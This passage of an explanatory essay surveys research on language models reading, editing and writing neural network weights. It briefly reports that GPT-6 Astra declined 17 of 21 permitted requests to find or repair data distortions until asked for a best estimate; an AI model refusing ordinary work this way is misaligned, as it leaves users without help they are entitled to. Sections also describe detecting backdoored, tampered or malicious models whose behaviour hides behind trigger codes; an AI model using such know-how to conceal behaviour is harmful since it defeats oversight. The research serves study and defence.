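1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one language model, giving each a different favourite topic.
2. Attach the same adapter to every copy and ask, "What topic were you trained on?"
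3. Train only the adapter until the copies give the right answers.
4. Attach the finished adapter to copies that played no part in its training, and ask the same question.

They made 4,760 copies and kept 100 of them for the last step. Each copy brought up its topic only when a message began with a particular code, so ordinary conversation rarely revealed it. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked the same question without it. Guessing the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Questioners did about as well as the adapter only if they already knew the code.

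The method also works for whole sentences. In a second experiment, each copy learned 100 invented news stories that expanded on a headline without containing it, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. A new adapter then had to produce the headline. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Prior knowledge cannot explain these scores. Every copy receives the same question and the same adapter, so only the fine-tuned weights can make the answers differ. These weights affect the answer by altering the copy's activations as it runs, and the copy does not inspect a list of them. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets weights or activations.

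The adapters are also specialised. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics, hardly better than no adapter. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test copies right for any of the five models they tried. They suggest that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be harder than producing the behaviour. For example, a program can visibly contain the answer "yes" without giving any practical way to find the password that leads to it. They call this explanation partly speculative. The codes also had only three digits, so anyone who knew their format could find the right one in at most 1,000 tries.

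### Running a network by reading it

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read the weights of other networks. These networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each, not counting the table that turns words into numbers. Each had learned to sort short sequences into ten classes by a random rule, so knowledge of the world could not help the language model. The model received each row of weights in place of a word, with a label showing which table the row came from.

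The reader first had to learn to multiply matching numbers and add the results, as the frost alarm does. In a simplified version of the task, accuracy stayed near chance (10 percent) for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92 percent. Without the labels, the reader never learned to do it.

Running a network means doing many such calculations in sequence. When Kabra and colleagues had the reader predict the result of a larger block of calculations in one step, accuracy plateaued at 45 percent. The block adds its result to its input, and a classifier that uses only the input gets 45.1 percent. The reader had learned this shortcut and was not using the weights.

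They then had the reader do only the multiplications, in five passes for each run of the target, and used ordinary code to combine the results and do everything else. This raised accuracy to 99 percent on targets the reader had never seen.

Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code could also do the multiplications, but they wanted to find out whether a language model can use weights as an input at all. The 99 percent therefore measures how well the model carries out a network's steps to arrive at a class. It does this without describing the network, like the person with a pencil who works through the Breakout network without knowing what game it is playing.

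### Words that come with the file

Unlike the frost alarm's file, a language model's file has a table that connects numbers to words. The table has a row of numbers for every word or word fragment, and developers publish the list of words with it. We can therefore work out which words should activate a feature without running the model. Suppose the row for "oven" is (4, 3) and the row for "Tuesday" is (−3, 4). Their products with the cooking direction, (0.8, 0.6), are 5 and 0, so "oven" should activate the cooking feature strongly and "Tuesday" should not.

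Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, describe features of GPT-2 and two models with one to two billion weights in this way. They first use a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates part of a layer's computation with a few features at a time. They keep words whose products stand out from the rest, and add words from earlier features that connect strongly to the feature being described. They then check these candidates from the weights by running the model on each word and discarding those that don't activate the feature. For features that respond to particular words, the resulting descriptions are at least as good as those a language model writes after seeing examples.

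Other features depend on context. A feature might respond to a name only if the name has already appeared in the text, and no list of words can express that. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that much of a transformer's behaviour cannot be interpreted from the weights alone. This conclusion holds for methods that examine connections one at a time. The weights and architecture still determine what the network does in every context, but a reader has to calculate it for each context or find a rule that covers many of them.

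### General models that read games

In weight-space programming, a general language model reads, edits or writes another network's weights without gradient-based training. Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the term on 2 November 2026 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, was not specially trained to read weights.

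*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises what Takehi and colleagues reported about Astra's ability to read weights. Astra named the game that each of four small networks played and the shape that each of three small image generators drew. It named the training language of three character-based models in all six attempts. It failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, but succeeded for all three pairs once it could see the models' attention patterns on sentences. Takehi and colleagues made only one to four attempts for most tasks and used few controls.

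Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, says in the Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. If so, its methods of analysis came from its training, even if its findings about a particular network are new.

Goworek and colleagues got the same result for the games in 12 of 12 runs. Shuffling changes only where the numbers sit within each table, so Astra's drop to chance on shuffled weights shows that it was using their arrangement. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, named the game in 50 of 132 runs on intact networks and 17 of 116 on shuffled ones, so it also got some information from the weights, but not enough to name the game reliably.

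Much of the arrangement is easy to see in the weights. The networks receive the game as several 10 × 10 grids, and the prompt lists what each grid shows, such as the player or moving objects. If nothing ever appears in a cell during training, the weights leading out of it stay close to their small starting values. Large weights therefore mark the places where things appeared, and a person can see them by colouring each cell according to the size of its weights. In Breakout, the large weights form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The positions come from the weights, but the word "player" comes from the prompt, and the reader supplies the name "Breakout" from their own knowledge of games.

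To separate these sources, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games, two of which they designed themselves. One was Whac-A-Mole, where moles appear in nine holes and the player must walk to a mole and then choose "do nothing" to hit it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier version of the network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found those six and called the game a treasure hunt. This is strong evidence that Astra was reading the weights, because prior knowledge of Whac-A-Mole would not have suggested six holes.

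However, it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a player that moves down past moving hazards to reach a moving target, but it called the game Frogger every time and did not identify the target as the source of the hazards. In the third game, the player stays on the middle row and uses "up" and "down" to shoot. In one run in three, Astra inferred that these actions must do something other than move the player, since the player never leaves the row.

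Only some of these mistakes are failures to read the weights. The asteroid network has to represent where the shots are but not who fired them, so its weights may not contain that information. The Whac-A-Mole network, however, has to output "do nothing" at the right moment, so the rule for doing so must be in its weights in some form, and Astra missed it.

### When the reader guesses

Kundu ran similar tests with Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that lacked the labelled grids, and made several attempts at each.

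| What Opus 5.5 had to name | Correct | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| An Atari game, from a network that plays it | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| A simple control task, with 8 inputs and 4 outputs | 7 of 20 | LunarLander |
| The same tasks, with 10 inputs and 5 outputs | 6 of 20 | A different task that has 10 inputs and 5 outputs |
| The shape an image generator draws | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
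| The language a character-based model learned | 5 of 15 | English |

The Atari networks receive 128 numbers from the console's memory instead of a picture. Opus 5.5 correctly identified which of these numbers had the largest weights, then compared their locations with published lists, recalled from training, of what each memory location holds. It read only the locations from the weights, not their labels. None of the lists it recalled fitted Ms. Pac-Man, and it got that game wrong every time.

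For the control tasks, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that all the networks would have the same layout. The first layout accidentally matched that of LunarLander, a standard task in which a spacecraft has to land, exactly, and Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. With the second layout, it was right in all seven replies in which it considered whether some inputs might be unused, and wrong in the other 21. The weights contained the information needed to identify the task, but a familiar layout usually kept Opus 5.5 from looking for it.

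Kundu removed the tables that connect numbers to characters from the character-based models, leaving only the middle layers. Opus 5.5 could analyse these layers with code but could not run them. It identified the language as English in all 15 runs, although one model had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters. It also looked for the attention head that copies earlier text, and its answer included the right one every time. A reader can therefore identify a mechanism without knowing what kind of text the network learned. The middle layers did contain a clue to the language. Opus 5.5 estimated that the Python model used many more characters than the others, but it dismissed the possibility that the text was code.

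*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) most clearly distinguishes what a model reads in the weights from what it remembers. Opus 5.5 received the weights of image classifiers as text, about 125,000 per classifier, with no tools and no class names. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a public dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual numbering, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals. Opus 5.5 identified the dataset and described this division.

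Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This doesn't change what the network has learned or how accurate it is. Opus 5.5 found the two groups at their new positions, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it then gave the outputs their usual CIFAR-10 names, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it identified the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. In another session, it described the problem: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

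Shuffling the weights had a different effect here than in the game experiment. Opus 5.5 still answered "CIFAR-10", though its stated confidence fell from 90 to 45 percent. It detected that the division between vehicles and animals was missing, but not that the weights had been shuffled.

Another classifier sorted satellite pictures into six kinds of land with 99.57 percent accuracy. Opus 5.5 said, with 70 percent confidence, that it classified animal photographs. Opus 5.5 correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of trees.

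Prior knowledge can also lead to correct descriptions. Some of the numbers in these files are running averages, which the software usually starts at 1 and which keep 90 percent of their old value at each training step. Where almost nothing new is added, three steps leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Opus 5.5 found values near 0.729 in one network and used its knowledge of these usual settings to conclude, correctly, that training had stopped after about three steps.

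Ahmed ran the label permutation only once, with a question that encouraged Opus 5.5 to name a well-known dataset. Nobody could be expected to follow a picture through 125,000 weights without a calculator, so the experiment shows what Opus 5.5 did when it could not finish the calculation.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A reader of a model's weights can sometimes tell that the model is unusual without being able to describe how. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the files of two language models with 190 million weights each and told it that someone had tampered with one. Astra could read the files but not run any code. It identified the tampered model in all ten runs when the tampering happened throughout training, and in seven of ten runs when it happened afterwards. Random guessing would get at least seven right about 17 percent of the time.

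They also tested pairs of adapters in which one made a model lie or try to scam people and the other gave it a harmless personality. Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 runs. Guessing would do that well only about 1 percent of the time. When the malicious behaviour was hidden until a certain cue appeared, Astra did no better than chance.

It never correctly described what any of the tampering did. For the model altered after training, it mostly concluded that someone had taught the model to stop writing early, but the model wrote gibberish in response to a cue. The ten correct answers about the other model may have been relatively easy to get, because the two models in that pair had been trained separately and differed much more.

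Kabra and colleagues trained a reader specifically to detect oddities in their toy networks. They trained it on about 4,400 networks, none with hidden malicious behaviour, to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead units. In a test with one kind of tampering, the reader gave a tampered network a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a mixture of four kinds, it did so 81 percent of the time. A simpler statistic was better on one of the four kinds but worse than guessing on another, while the reader scored between 74 and 89 percent on each.

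At a setting that catches 94 percent of tampered networks, the reader also flags 20 percent of clean ones. If 10 networks in 1,000 had been tampered with, it would find about nine and raise 198 false alarms. Kabra and colleagues say the reader detects statistical traces that tend to accompany tampering, not the mechanism itself. They did not test whether a smaller detector with no knowledge of language would do as well.

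Kundu got a better result on the sycophancy question, on which Astra had failed. In each run, Opus 5.5 used code to compare the weights of two small Gemma models, one of which had learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. It identified the sycophantic model in all six runs. Kundu had provided the table that connects numbers to words, so Opus 5.5 could calculate which model copied answer labels such as "A" and "B" more strongly to its output. The test used only three pairs of models, and copying a label may leave a clearer mark in the weights than most kinds of sycophancy.

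Opus 5.5 also had an advantage over Astra in the tampering tests, because its question specified the kind of behaviour to look for. It had to work out what sycophancy would look like in the weights and check for it. Astra had only the information that something was wrong, and would have had to produce both a description of the behaviour and the evidence for it.

### Whether the weights add anything to behaviour

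A reader that can run a network may not need to see its weights. Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Computation, not weight access*, using networks that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage. They invented the patients, so they knew which relationships the networks should have learned. Ten of the inputs were made-up laboratory values with neutral names, so that medical knowledge would not help.

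In some networks, the risk rose only when one laboratory value was above 6. In others, it rose only when two values were both high. A third group had no planted relationship and served as a control. GPT-6 Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions, which makes this a round-trip test. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if its strength in the formula was at least half the correct value. A dash means they did not test that combination.

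| Weights in the network | Weights, no tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra was reliable only up to about 1,000 weights. The table makes its results at 3,457 weights look better than they were, because a formula could contain the planted relationship and still fit the network badly. Even for control networks of that size, the fit ranged from −0.54 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

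In the failed replies, Astra wrote that it could not do all the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the risk changes around an average patient and extended those changes in straight lines. Suppose the risk score rises by 1.6 only if two values are both high. A straight-line formula has to give each value a fixed share of that rise, such as 0.8. It then predicts a rise of 0.8 for a patient with one high value, whose risk score does not actually rise.

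On small networks, Astra's findings reflected the function that the weights compute. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units in two networks of 105 weights and reversed the signs of the weights into and out of half of those units. This changed the list of weights but not the networks' behaviour, and Astra found the same relationships as before at nearly the same strengths.

With the calculator, a tool for running Python code, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, including those at two sizes not shown in the table, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on control networks. In some of these runs the tool gave access to the weights, and in others only to the network's predictions for any hypothetical patient Astra specified. Liu and Yang found no measurable difference between the two kinds of access.

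They also trained a network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. With the calculator, Astra identified this group in all six runs, including three without access to the weights. A short search program found nearly the same group in under a second, but its designers knew what form the answer would take, while Astra had to decide what to look for.

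The instructions also affected how often Astra answered. When the system instruction was only "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair such distortions, usually because the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph asking for its best estimate, it declined none of 24. Some of what a description seems to leave out may therefore be missing only because of how the request was worded.

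Astra's descriptions of the weights were accurate even about effects that arose by accident in training. For each control network, it listed three to eight small effects that were in the network but not in the rules that had produced the patients. A doctor would be wrong to treat these effects as medical findings.

These networks had at most 20 inputs, and their predictions changed smoothly, so testing them on a well-chosen set of invented patients could reveal nearly everything they did. Testing is much less effective for behaviour that needs a rare input. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, 20 ordinary questions revealed almost nothing about a topic hidden behind a code, while the adapter usually identified it. Reading the weights is therefore most useful when nobody knows which inputs to try. So far, finding such hidden behaviour in the weights has required a reader trained for one narrow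 question. Astra, reading without tools, could not pick out the adapters whose behaviour was hidden in a similar way.

### Limits of the reader and limits of language

Most of what these readers missed can be described briefly in plain English, for example "Choose 'do nothing' to hit the mole" or "the risk rises only if both values are high". Astra wrote a formula for the second kind of relationship as soon as it had a calculator. The three-digit codes that the adapters failed to report are also easy to write down. Today's readers leave these things out, but better tools or training could reduce the omissions.

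The reader is also limited by the size of the file. The most compact format that Kundu used for reading takes about 2.6 tokens per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would take about 21 billion tokens, far more than any current language model can process at once. A reader could use code to search the file, as Opus 5.5 did with the Gemma models, but it would need something specific to search for.

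Class names are missing for a different reason. The CIFAR-10 classifier's file doesn't record that output 2 is called "bird". But a reader that could work out which pictures activate that output could recognise birds in them. It would still be using its own knowledge of birds, but it wouldn't have to remember how the classes were numbered.

Only one of these readers, the one Kabra and colleagues trained to spot oddities, was limited by its language. It had to answer from a fixed list of words such as "normal", "large" and "yes", so its answers could not describe what a suspicious network would do, regardless of what it had learned from the weights. This is an example of Kukla's weak ineffability, in which a particular language has no sentence for something. A larger vocabulary would remove the limit.

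None of the experiments could have revealed something that English cannot express, because researchers need to know the right description in advance to mark the answers. They therefore plant a relationship, a topic or a behaviour that they can put into words. Even when Astra picks out a tampered model but cannot describe what is wrong with it, the people who altered the model can describe the change in a sentence.

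To establish a limit of language, a reader would have to recognise some property reliably in new networks and show, by altering the weights, that it affects what the networks do. People and machines with enough computing power would then have to keep failing to describe it. The middle layers of Ahmed's classifiers would be one place to look, because they may contain visual features that nobody has named. Opus 5.5 reported that it had only sampled these layers, though it had read the first and last layers closely.

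## Whether a description can be turned back into working weights

A description of a network can be true and still omit something the network needs. A round-trip test can reveal the omission. A competent reader who has never seen the weights tries to build a working network from the description, and should succeed if it contains everything that matters. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the reader may have lacked the skill or time to use a good description.

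In most experiments so far, a language model receives a description of a task, such as the rules of a game, rather than of an existing network. Any network that does the task well counts as a success. These experiments can show that words are enough to specify a working network, but a trained network may contain much that no description of its task mentions.

### Networks written from the rules of a game

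Takehi and colleagues, who introduced weight-space programming, gave GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of a miniature Breakout and a network whose 20,486 weights were all zero. Astra had to fill in the weights in a single reply, without using tools or running the network. The resulting network scored 517. A network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error.

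Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They think the comparison with PPO makes Astra look too good, because other researchers have reported about 679 points with better-tuned PPO, though possibly with different scoring. They also invented two versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down, and asked Astra to write networks for them. The new networks averaged 515 points on both versions, while Astra's network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them. Astra could not have remembered a network for either version, so it must have worked from the code it received.

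The 815 nonzero weights in Astra's standard network have a median size of 10, compared with 0.08 in a network that learns the game with PPO. The weights leading into the standard network's second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so the units there switch fully on or off like perceptrons.

Language models can also turn the network back into text. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the two Python programs that match the network in all 49,189 tested game states, Astra in four minutes and Opus 5.5 in six. Over 1,000 games, the programs averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. Both models could translate the network even when they knew nothing about the game. They also translated much weaker networks, including one that scored a single point, and the programs reproduced those networks' mistakes. Each program is a complete description of what its network does in the states tested, and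 a programmer could write new weights from it. The new weights would probably be different numbers but play the game the same way.

These networks are easy to translate because a plan for each existed before its weights did. Earlier models could write the plan but had trouble turning it into weights. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored only about 31. On another game, Asterix, GPT-5.6 Sol's program scored 301 and its network about 15. Even Astra's networks score only between half and two thirds as much as its programs.

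*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) measured this loss on 20 unpublished games. The writers read each game's source code and had to produce a player for levels they had not seen, which they could revise up to three times. With a fixed network design of 57,289 weights, the best writer's networks succeeded in 56 percent of attempts. Python programs by the four strongest writers succeeded in 97 to 100 percent. When these four designed their own networks, the networks succeeded in 68 to 90 percent. In these networks, which Lehmann calls "programs in network form", 93 percent of the weights were exactly zero.

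A written network that plays well can still get worse with further training. Lehmann found that PPO's first change to the weights of the fixed design removed most of the networks' success, and that random noise of the same size did too. A description of how to play can therefore be good enough to produce a network that plays well but not one that can go on learning.

### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits a written network because a few rules are enough to play it well. Goworek and colleagues chose handwritten digits as a contrast, because nobody knows a short program for reading them. Astra again had one reply and no tools, and it saw no images. It had to fill in the weights of a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and two hidden layers of 32 units.

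| Method | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
| Weights written by Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| The same network design, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra gave the first layer of its networks detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and used the second layer to match these features against several forms of each digit. The networks recognised 74 to 86 percent of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23 percent of the 9s. To rule out memorisation, Goworek and colleagues also asked for networks that read digits turned sideways. These did equally well, averaging 49.4 percent.

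The two tasks differed in what Astra knew about them, as well as in whether a short program can do them. The source code of Breakout determines the result of every move, but the instruction to classify handwritten digits does not determine how people write a 9, so Astra had to rely on whatever it had learned about handwriting in training. The results therefore don't establish that a task with a short program can be put into language without loss, while a task without one loses about half of what matters.

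A longer text could have supplied some of this. The average images used by the simpler method contain 10 × 784 = 7,840 numbers, which anyone could print. Suppose the method picks the average image m with the smallest squared difference from a new image x:

|x − m|² = |x|² − 2(x · m) + |m|²

Here x · m is the sum of the products of matching pixels. Since |x|² is the same for all ten digits, the best match is the digit with the largest value of x · m − |m|²/2. A single unit can calculate this with the pixels of m as its weights and −|m|²/2 as its bias. Ten such units fit into the network that Astra had to fill in, so a reader with the printed averages could have written a network that gets about 82 percent right.

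A text can therefore supply much of what Astra's networks lacked, but as a long list of numbers instead of a few rules. This favours the view that trained weights are too irregular to summarise over the view that some of their contents cannot be expressed in human language. The experiment does not show how long a text would need to be to close the 14.7-point gap between the average images and the trained network.

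Go falls between the two tasks, since its rules are short but nobody can state briefly how to play it well. Kundu had Opus 5.5 write networks with 1.48 million weights to play Go on a small board. One network, which Opus 5.5 wrote without seeing it play, won between 85 and 94 percent of its games against each of three trained networks. It contained rules such as capturing stones when possible and not filling in one's own safe spaces.

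In a longer run, Opus 5.5 could test its network on 50 batches of games. Better rules about chains of stones under attack raised its success against the largest opponent from 62 to 84 percent, but later additions helped little. Opus 5.5 said its networks still lacked the ability to judge which groups of stones will survive, which is what Lillicrap and Kording's account of Go would predict. The opponents were weak, though. A simple bot that captures when it can and otherwise moves almost at random won 42 percent of its games against the largest of them.

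### Medical knowledge without images

Medical images are a harder test of the same kind because no program defines a disease, though textbooks describe what doctors look for. In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to write small image classifiers in one reply, without seeing any images. The networks had 591 to 6,974 weights and took 28 × 28 pixel images as input.

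The researchers scored the networks by AUC. For a yes-or-no task, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six tasks, Opus 5.5's networks averaged 0.719 and Astra's 0.711. Training the same network on only 256 labelled images gave 0.828.

Some of the information came from facts Opus 5.5 had memorized about a dataset, rather than from the prompt or general medical knowledge. Its answer for breast ultrasound correctly stated that about 73 percent of the images in that public dataset are normal or benign, and it set a bias to match. This kind of bias does not affect the AUC in a yes-or-no task.

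A seventh task required the network to tell whether a uterus bends forwards or backwards, using recent synthetic scans that neither model is likely to have seen. Opus 5.5's networks scored 0.764, but Astra's scored 0.136, far worse than chance. Astra had applied the definition literally, comparing the upper part of the image with the lower part as if the cervical canal were there, but the images did not have that layout.

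Reversing every answer from Astra's networks would raise their AUC from 0.136 to 0.864, which is better than Opus 5.5's result. The networks detected most of the relevant difference but ranked the images in the wrong direction, and one bit of feedback would have corrected this. A low score can therefore result from one missing fact about the input as well as from a large body of knowledge that nobody has put into words. Training on 117 labelled images still did much better, with an AUC of 0.996.

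Lindholz and colleagues suggest using written networks for new or rare diseases, when a doctor has published a description of a few cases but there are too few images to train a network. A hospital could inspect such a network before using it, because each weight has a stated reason. It would also need to test the network on at least a few real images, or it might not notice if the answers were reversed.

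### Data, feedback and the writer's skill

If missing data were the only problem, a language model should write good weights once it can read the data. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, gave a language model small, complete tables of data in its prompt and asked it to write every weight of a network that predicts one column from the others. The model had to find the pattern without running code, and it could not test the network.

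On problems where a straight-line formula was best, the written network did as well as the best such formula. On three more complicated problems, its errors were as low as the randomness in the data allowed, and on two of these it beat every method that Garrido Merchán had fitted to the data, including training the same network. So written words and numbers can contain what a network needs to learn from a table. But Garrido Merchán had generated these tables from known rules, so the model was recovering something that already had a short description.

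The model failed on two other problems, where the pattern depended on a combination of the columns it had examined, as when a risk depends on the sum of two measurements and hardly shows in either one alone. Another language model solved one of the two, so at least that failure was not due to a limit of the text. A third model wrote networks for every problem, but some predicted worse than always guessing the average, even though the model had forecast that they would do well.

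Limiting the model to a single reply also affects the result. Kundu asked Opus 5.5 for networks that swing up a two-part pendulum, a standard task. Scores are negative, and values closer to zero are better. Without feedback, the median score was −283. When Opus 5.5 could watch five batches of attempts and revise the weights, the score rose to −85, close to the −76 of a fully trained network. At first the pendulum never swung up, and Opus 5.5 worked out from the recorded attempts that its network was pushing in the wrong direction.

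Feedback helps only if the writer uses it well. With five batches of feedback on an Atari version of Breakout, Opus 5.5 produced a network that scored 0 because it never served the ball, after a last change that Opus 5.5 could no longer test. With 25 batches, two runs scored 185 and 92, against a median of 27 without feedback.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) reports a similar result with a physical machine. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable had to adapt a steering network with 253 weights to a tractor with slower-reacting steering than the one it was trained for. Without simulated tests, Fable's repairs worked only occasionally. With up to 25 tests, both models repaired the network and also wrote a working one from zeros, though each did so in only one session. The networks then steered the real tractor without anyone having to intervene. Ordinary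 training gave greater accuracy but needed far more simulation.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra no digit images and only one attempt, which probably explains some of the loss on digits. To isolate what the words leave out, one language model could study the trained digit network and the images, then write the best description it can. A second model could write weights from that description and test them without limit on images that neither model had used. Even then, Lehmann's results suggest that the second model might lose something when it turns a good plan into weights.

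### Changing a few weights

An edit needs a much shorter description than a whole network, because the existing weights supply the rest. In one of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, a trained network drove a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. Astra changed 3.5 percent of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. The edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car is over the ramp, so the original network drives the rest of the way.

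Kundu tried similar repairs with Opus 5.5. One network had to drive a car up a hill too steep to climb directly, but always pushed to the right and never reached the top. Each of Opus 5.5's five edits raised its success rate from 0 to at least 99.9 percent. Another network hovered a spacecraft without ever landing, and the best of five edits made it land in the right place 85.6 percent of the time.

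Opus 5.5 correctly identified why each network failed, but it did not repair what the network had learned. For the car, it added the textbook rule of pushing in the direction the car is already moving. For the spacecraft, it rebuilt a landing program that comes with the simulation software. The prompt only mentioned this program, so Opus 5.5 had to recall it. Nine of the ten edits switched off the trained units altogether. A repair can therefore restore the behaviour while discarding what the original weights contained.

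Takehi and colleagues tested the most widely reported edit, to the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Besides reading the weights, Astra used Python and could test the model on 50 batches of practice problems. With only 10 or 25 batches, its edits hardly helped.

Qwen scored so badly at first because it usually repeated itself until it reached the maximum answer length. Astra found a direction in the activations associated with these loops and changed 131,072 weights in two layers to remove it. When Kundu repeated the baseline test, every answer that the unedited model finished was correct, so the edit only had to let the model finish and did not have to teach it any mathematics.

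Opus 5.5 got a similar improvement by changing different weights.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 score | Answers that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, in the original study | 0 | 7.9% | 93.0% |
| Astra's edit, 50 batches | 131,072 | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| Unedited, in Kundu's study | 0 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Opus 5.5's edit, 25 batches | 8,192 | 55.2% | 28.8% |
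| Opus 5.5's edit, 50 batches | 6,144 | 58.1% | 32.7% |
| Only the first part of that 50-batch edit | 1,024 | 20.9% | 79.0% |

Opus 5.5's edits had two parts. The first made the model's choice of words more random. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 0, the first is about 148 times as likely at T = 0.6 and about 20 times as likely at T = 1. Multiplying all the scores by 0.6 while leaving T at 0.6 has the same effect as raising T to 1. Opus 5.5 used a factor of 0.6 in two of its runs and 0.68 in the 50-batch run. The first part alone produced about a third of the improvement.

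The second part made the model less likely to write "Wait", which the loops usually repeated, and more likely to write the marker that ends its reasoning. Opus 5.5 considered removing a direction inside the network, as Astra had done, but decided that the direction it had found mixed looping with ordinary reasoning.

"Stop the model from repeating itself" describes the purpose of Astra's edit and Opus 5.5's edit equally well, but a reader could not tell from it which weights changed. The edits also had different side effects. On a test of following instructions, Astra's version scored 62.3 percent and Opus 5.5's scored 54.2 percent. To predict such differences, a description would have to include the mechanism.

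Neither Astra nor Opus 5.5 could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for weight-space programming, also found that language models can write small control networks but cannot yet repair or compress large language models without seriously damaging other abilities. So far, it has been easier to remove an obstacle in a language model with a short instruction than to add an ability.

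### Generators that learn to write weights

A general language model has to infer each weight from what it has learned about networks. Researchers can instead train a generator specifically to produce weights. *NeuroGen* (2025), for example, further trains a language model on saved networks to generate weights from a description of the data, the task and the architecture. Text2Weight and Text-to-LoRA also start from a task description, and Text-to-LoRA produces an adapter for a language model.

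Most of the information in the weights such a generator produces cannot come from the description. A 200-character task description carries about 200 bits, at one bit per character. An adapter with 65,536 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 1,048,576 bits. If the generator always gives the same output for the same text, descriptions of this length can select only about 2^200 of the 2^1,048,576 possible adapters. The generator has to supply everything that these adapters have in common.

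A description can be turned back into working weights if useful networks have much in common. *Position*, a paper that argues for treating weights as a standard kind of data for generative AI, claims that good models occupy small, highly structured regions of the space of possible weights. If so, the description only has to specify a place within such a region, provided that whoever rebuilds the weights already knows the region.

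A generator can do fairly well without any description of the task. Lindholz and colleagues cite GHN-2, which receives only a diagram of a network's wiring and fills in all the weights at once. Networks with these weights classified 58.6 percent of the pictures in CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 93.5 percent after ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing. The improvement over guessing had to come from the wiring and what the generator had learned earlier.

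Researchers can measure how much a description adds by giving the generator a description of an unrelated task, or none at all, and seeing how much worse the resulting network does. If an adapter made from "sort these reviews by mood" detects spam almost as well as one made from a description of spam, the spam description added little.

Program-as-Weights, the system that compiles a plain-language specification into a small neural program, instead divides the work between that program and a separate network, called an interpreter, that runs it. The researchers train the compiler and interpreter for this purpose. The compiled file is unusable without the interpreter, just as the frost alarm's weights are unusable without the architecture. The file can be small because it does not have to contain abilities the interpreter already has.

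### When the learned parameters are text

A system can avoid translating words into weights if it stores what it learns as text. Verbalized Machine Learning, a method that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses one language model to answer questions according to a written rule and another to improve the rule. For the frost alarm, the rule might begin as "fires below 1 degree". If frost then forms at 2 degrees, the rule is wrong, and the second model might change it to "fires below 3 degrees". The weights of both language models stay the same, and anyone can read what the system has learned.

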